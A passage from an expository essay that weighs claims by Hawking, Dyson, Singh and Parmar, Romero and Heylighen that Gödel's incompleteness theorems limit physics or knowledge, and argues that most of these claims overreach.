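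Alvir's favourite logic allows infinitely long sentences, so a single axiom can state that every number is 0, or 1, or 2, and so on. This excludes the extra elements of nonstandard models. But Väänänen's trade-off also applies, because some proofs are infinitely long and no person could write them out. Alvir grants that the mathematical results alone cannot settle whether every question has an answer, so her optimism, like Post's, rests on an expectation about future mathematicians.

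Juliette Kennedy, a philosopher and logician at the University of Helsinki, told Wolchover that attempts to master the conceptual order will always fail, in mathematics or any other domain. She added that "we should be glad to have failed", because failure was the more interesting outcome. Her claim about "any other domain" is broader than the theorems, since Tarski's theory settles every question of elementary geometry. Whether to be glad depends on temperament as well as argument. Hermann Weyl, a former collaborator of Hilbert's, called Gödel's discovery a "constant drain on the enthusiasm" he brought to his research.

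Barrow sorts commentators on Gödel into optimists and pessimists, who both argue from the same theorem. The sorting is somewhat rough. Barrow counts Jaki as a pessimist, although Jaki's essay ends by assuring physicists that they will always have new problems. He also includes Lucas and Penrose, who used the theorem to argue that the mind surpasses every machine.

Barrow's main example of an optimist is the physicist Freeman Dyson. Gödel had proved that pure mathematics is inexhaustible, and Dyson wrote, "I hope that an analogous situation exists in the physical world". Elsewhere he claimed more strongly that "because of Gödel's theorem, physics is inexhaustible too". According to *The Relativity of Existence* (2012), Feferman objected to this and Dyson later conceded the point. The equations of physics cannot decide every sentence of arithmetic, but they may still describe the physical world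 completely, just as the theory that combines PA with the four lamps completely describes the lamps.

Stephen Hawking suggested in 1980 that theoretical physics might reach its goal by the end of the century. In *Godel and the End of Physics* (2002), he doubted that a finite number of principles could describe the universe, and he found this "very reminiscent" of Gödel's theorem.

Hawking first links Gödel's theorem to physics by arguing that a physical theory is a mathematical model, so an unprovable mathematical statement could correspond to an unanswerable physical question. His example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In physical terms, the conjecture is that we can divide any even number of wooden blocks above 2 into two piles so that neither can be arranged in a rectangle (a single row does not count). But for any particular number of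 blocks, we can settle the question by trying all the divisions, so Hawking says this is not the kind of unpredictability he means.

Hawking puts more weight on self-reference. Physicists and their models are part of the universe they describe. Storing information takes energy, and too much energy in one place collapses into a black hole, which limits how much information a region can hold. A model inside the universe therefore cannot be arbitrarily detailed. Since a physical theory refers to itself in this way, as Gödel's sentence does, he expects it to be either inconsistent or incomplete.

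The storage limit is a serious consideration, but it comes from the physics of black holes, not from Gödel's theorems. It restricts how precisely anyone can record the state of the universe, and so how precisely they can predict its future, though the universe's laws might still fit on a page. Self-reference alone does not cause incompleteness. For example, a library catalogue can contain a correct entry for itself.

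Hawking ends by saying he is glad the search will never finish, because without new discoveries "we would stagnate". He adds that Gödel's theorem ensured there would always be work for mathematicians. But mathematicians can find plenty of work in a complete theory too, as they did with the question of the thirteenth ball until 1953.

Incompleteness also does not guarantee that the work will be interesting. Mathematicians could keep adding consistency statements to PA forever, but few would want to spend their careers on that. Luminet, who finds Hawking's use of the theorem unsound, describes incompleteness as a "moving limit" because one can always add an undecided sentence as an axiom and continue. That is accurate, but whether the next axiom leads to interesting work depends on what it is about.

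### A precondition of knowledge

Kennedy and Hawking welcome incompleteness, but neither claims that knowledge would be impossible without it. Singh and Parmar make that claim in their introduction, and add that attempts to settle every sentence "quantitatively destroy knowledge".

Singh and Parmar's introduction makes the result sound like an extension of Gödel's, but it follows from their definitions alone and would hold even if Hilbert had been right and PA were complete. In that case, they would have to say that PA left nothing to know about numbers, whereas most mathematicians of the 1920s would have said that it made everything about numbers knowable. Gödel's theorem is needed only to show that the usual theories of arithmetic have informative sentences.

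The important premise is that a sentence can express knowledge only if it is informative, meaning that it distinguishes among admissible possibilities. This is compatible with Singh and Parmar's caveat that informativeness is not knowledge in the epistemologists' sense, since it could be necessary for knowledge without being sufficient. But the claim that it is necessary needs an argument, and they present it as a comment explaining their definition.

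The best argument for it may come from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who proposed in 1970 that knowing something means ruling out the relevant alternatives. For example, a zoo visitor who knows that an animal is a zebra can rule out that it is a lion or a giraffe. On this account, knowledge does involve a contrast with other possibilities, much as Singh and Parmar suggest.

But Dretske's visitor knows that the animal is a zebra because she has ruled out the alternatives. His account therefore supports only the weaker claim, which held for the lamps, that some alternatives must be open before she looks. Singh and Parmar's conclusion about complete systems requires some alternatives to stay open afterwards.

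### Descriptions that leave things out

Two other arguments sound similar because they also count against complete knowledge. But they concern incomplete descriptions, which omit some of the facts, rather than theories with undecided sentences.

Romero (2026), in *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness*, compares Gödel's theorem with one Roger Penrose proved in 1965. Physicists call a model of space and time incomplete if some path through it stops after a finite length and cannot continue. Penrose showed that, under quite general conditions, Einstein's theory of gravity leads to such models when matter collapses. Romero sees a parallel because each theorem reveals a limit of a theory from within. He also notes that Penrose's theorem does not involve self-reference in the logical sense, and that physicists may escape its limit by adopting a different theory. Changing theories does not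 help with Gödel's theorem if the new theory meets the same conditions.

Romero adds that we cannot have complete knowledge and need not regret it, because "complete knowledge is useless for real understanding". To understand something, we have to separate what is essential from what is not. He quotes Jorge Luis Borges's story about Funes, a man who remembers every detail of everything he has seen and can hardly think, because thinking requires forgetting differences and generalising.

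This is a sensible point about human minds, but Funes is unlike a complete theory because he has the details without the generalisations, and a complete theory contains both. The complete theory of the lamps includes "at least three lamps are on" as well as the state of each lamp. Someone who understands quadratic equations has picked out one useful fact, the rule about b² − 4c, from a theory that also settles every other question in its language, so choosing what to attend to does not require that anything be undecided.

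Romero's remark about understanding therefore does not depend on Gödel's theorems, but he draws a separate lesson from them. He thinks they lead mathematicians towards an endless series of stronger systems and a larger role for informal intuition, a view close to those of Post and Alvir.

The other argument comes from cybernetics, the study of systems that control themselves or their surroundings. *The Principle of Incomplete Knowledge* (Heylighen, 1993) states that the model inside any control system is necessarily incomplete. A thermostat, for example, registers the temperature of a room but not the number of people in it. Most of Heylighen's reasons are physical or practical. Signals travel no faster than light, so information is always slightly out of date when it arrives, and decision-makers never have all the information they need to make the best choice. A model must also be simpler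 than what it represents. A weather model that followed every molecule of air in real time would not finish its forecast before the weather arrived.

One of his reasons does relate to Gödel. A principle of Lars Löfgren's, which Heylighen describes as a generalisation of the incompleteness theorem, implies that no system can represent itself completely. This is true only in some senses of "represent". A program can contain a full copy of its own text, and some of Alexander's truthful machines know which program they are. But Turing's theorem rules out a general method for predicting what programs will do, so a system may be unable to work out all the effects of its own actions.

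Heylighen's principle also differs from logical incompleteness, and a theory can have either without the other. Presburger's theory of addition leaves out multiplication but decides every sentence of its own language, while PA includes multiplication and leaves some sentences undecided. A thermostat's model may settle every question it can represent.

The forecasting argument does show that a model must omit most of the facts to predict events before they happen. But when a forecast of rain gives us knowledge, it does so because the model got the relevant features of the weather right. Leaving out the individual molecules made the forecast fast enough to be useful, but did not make it correct.
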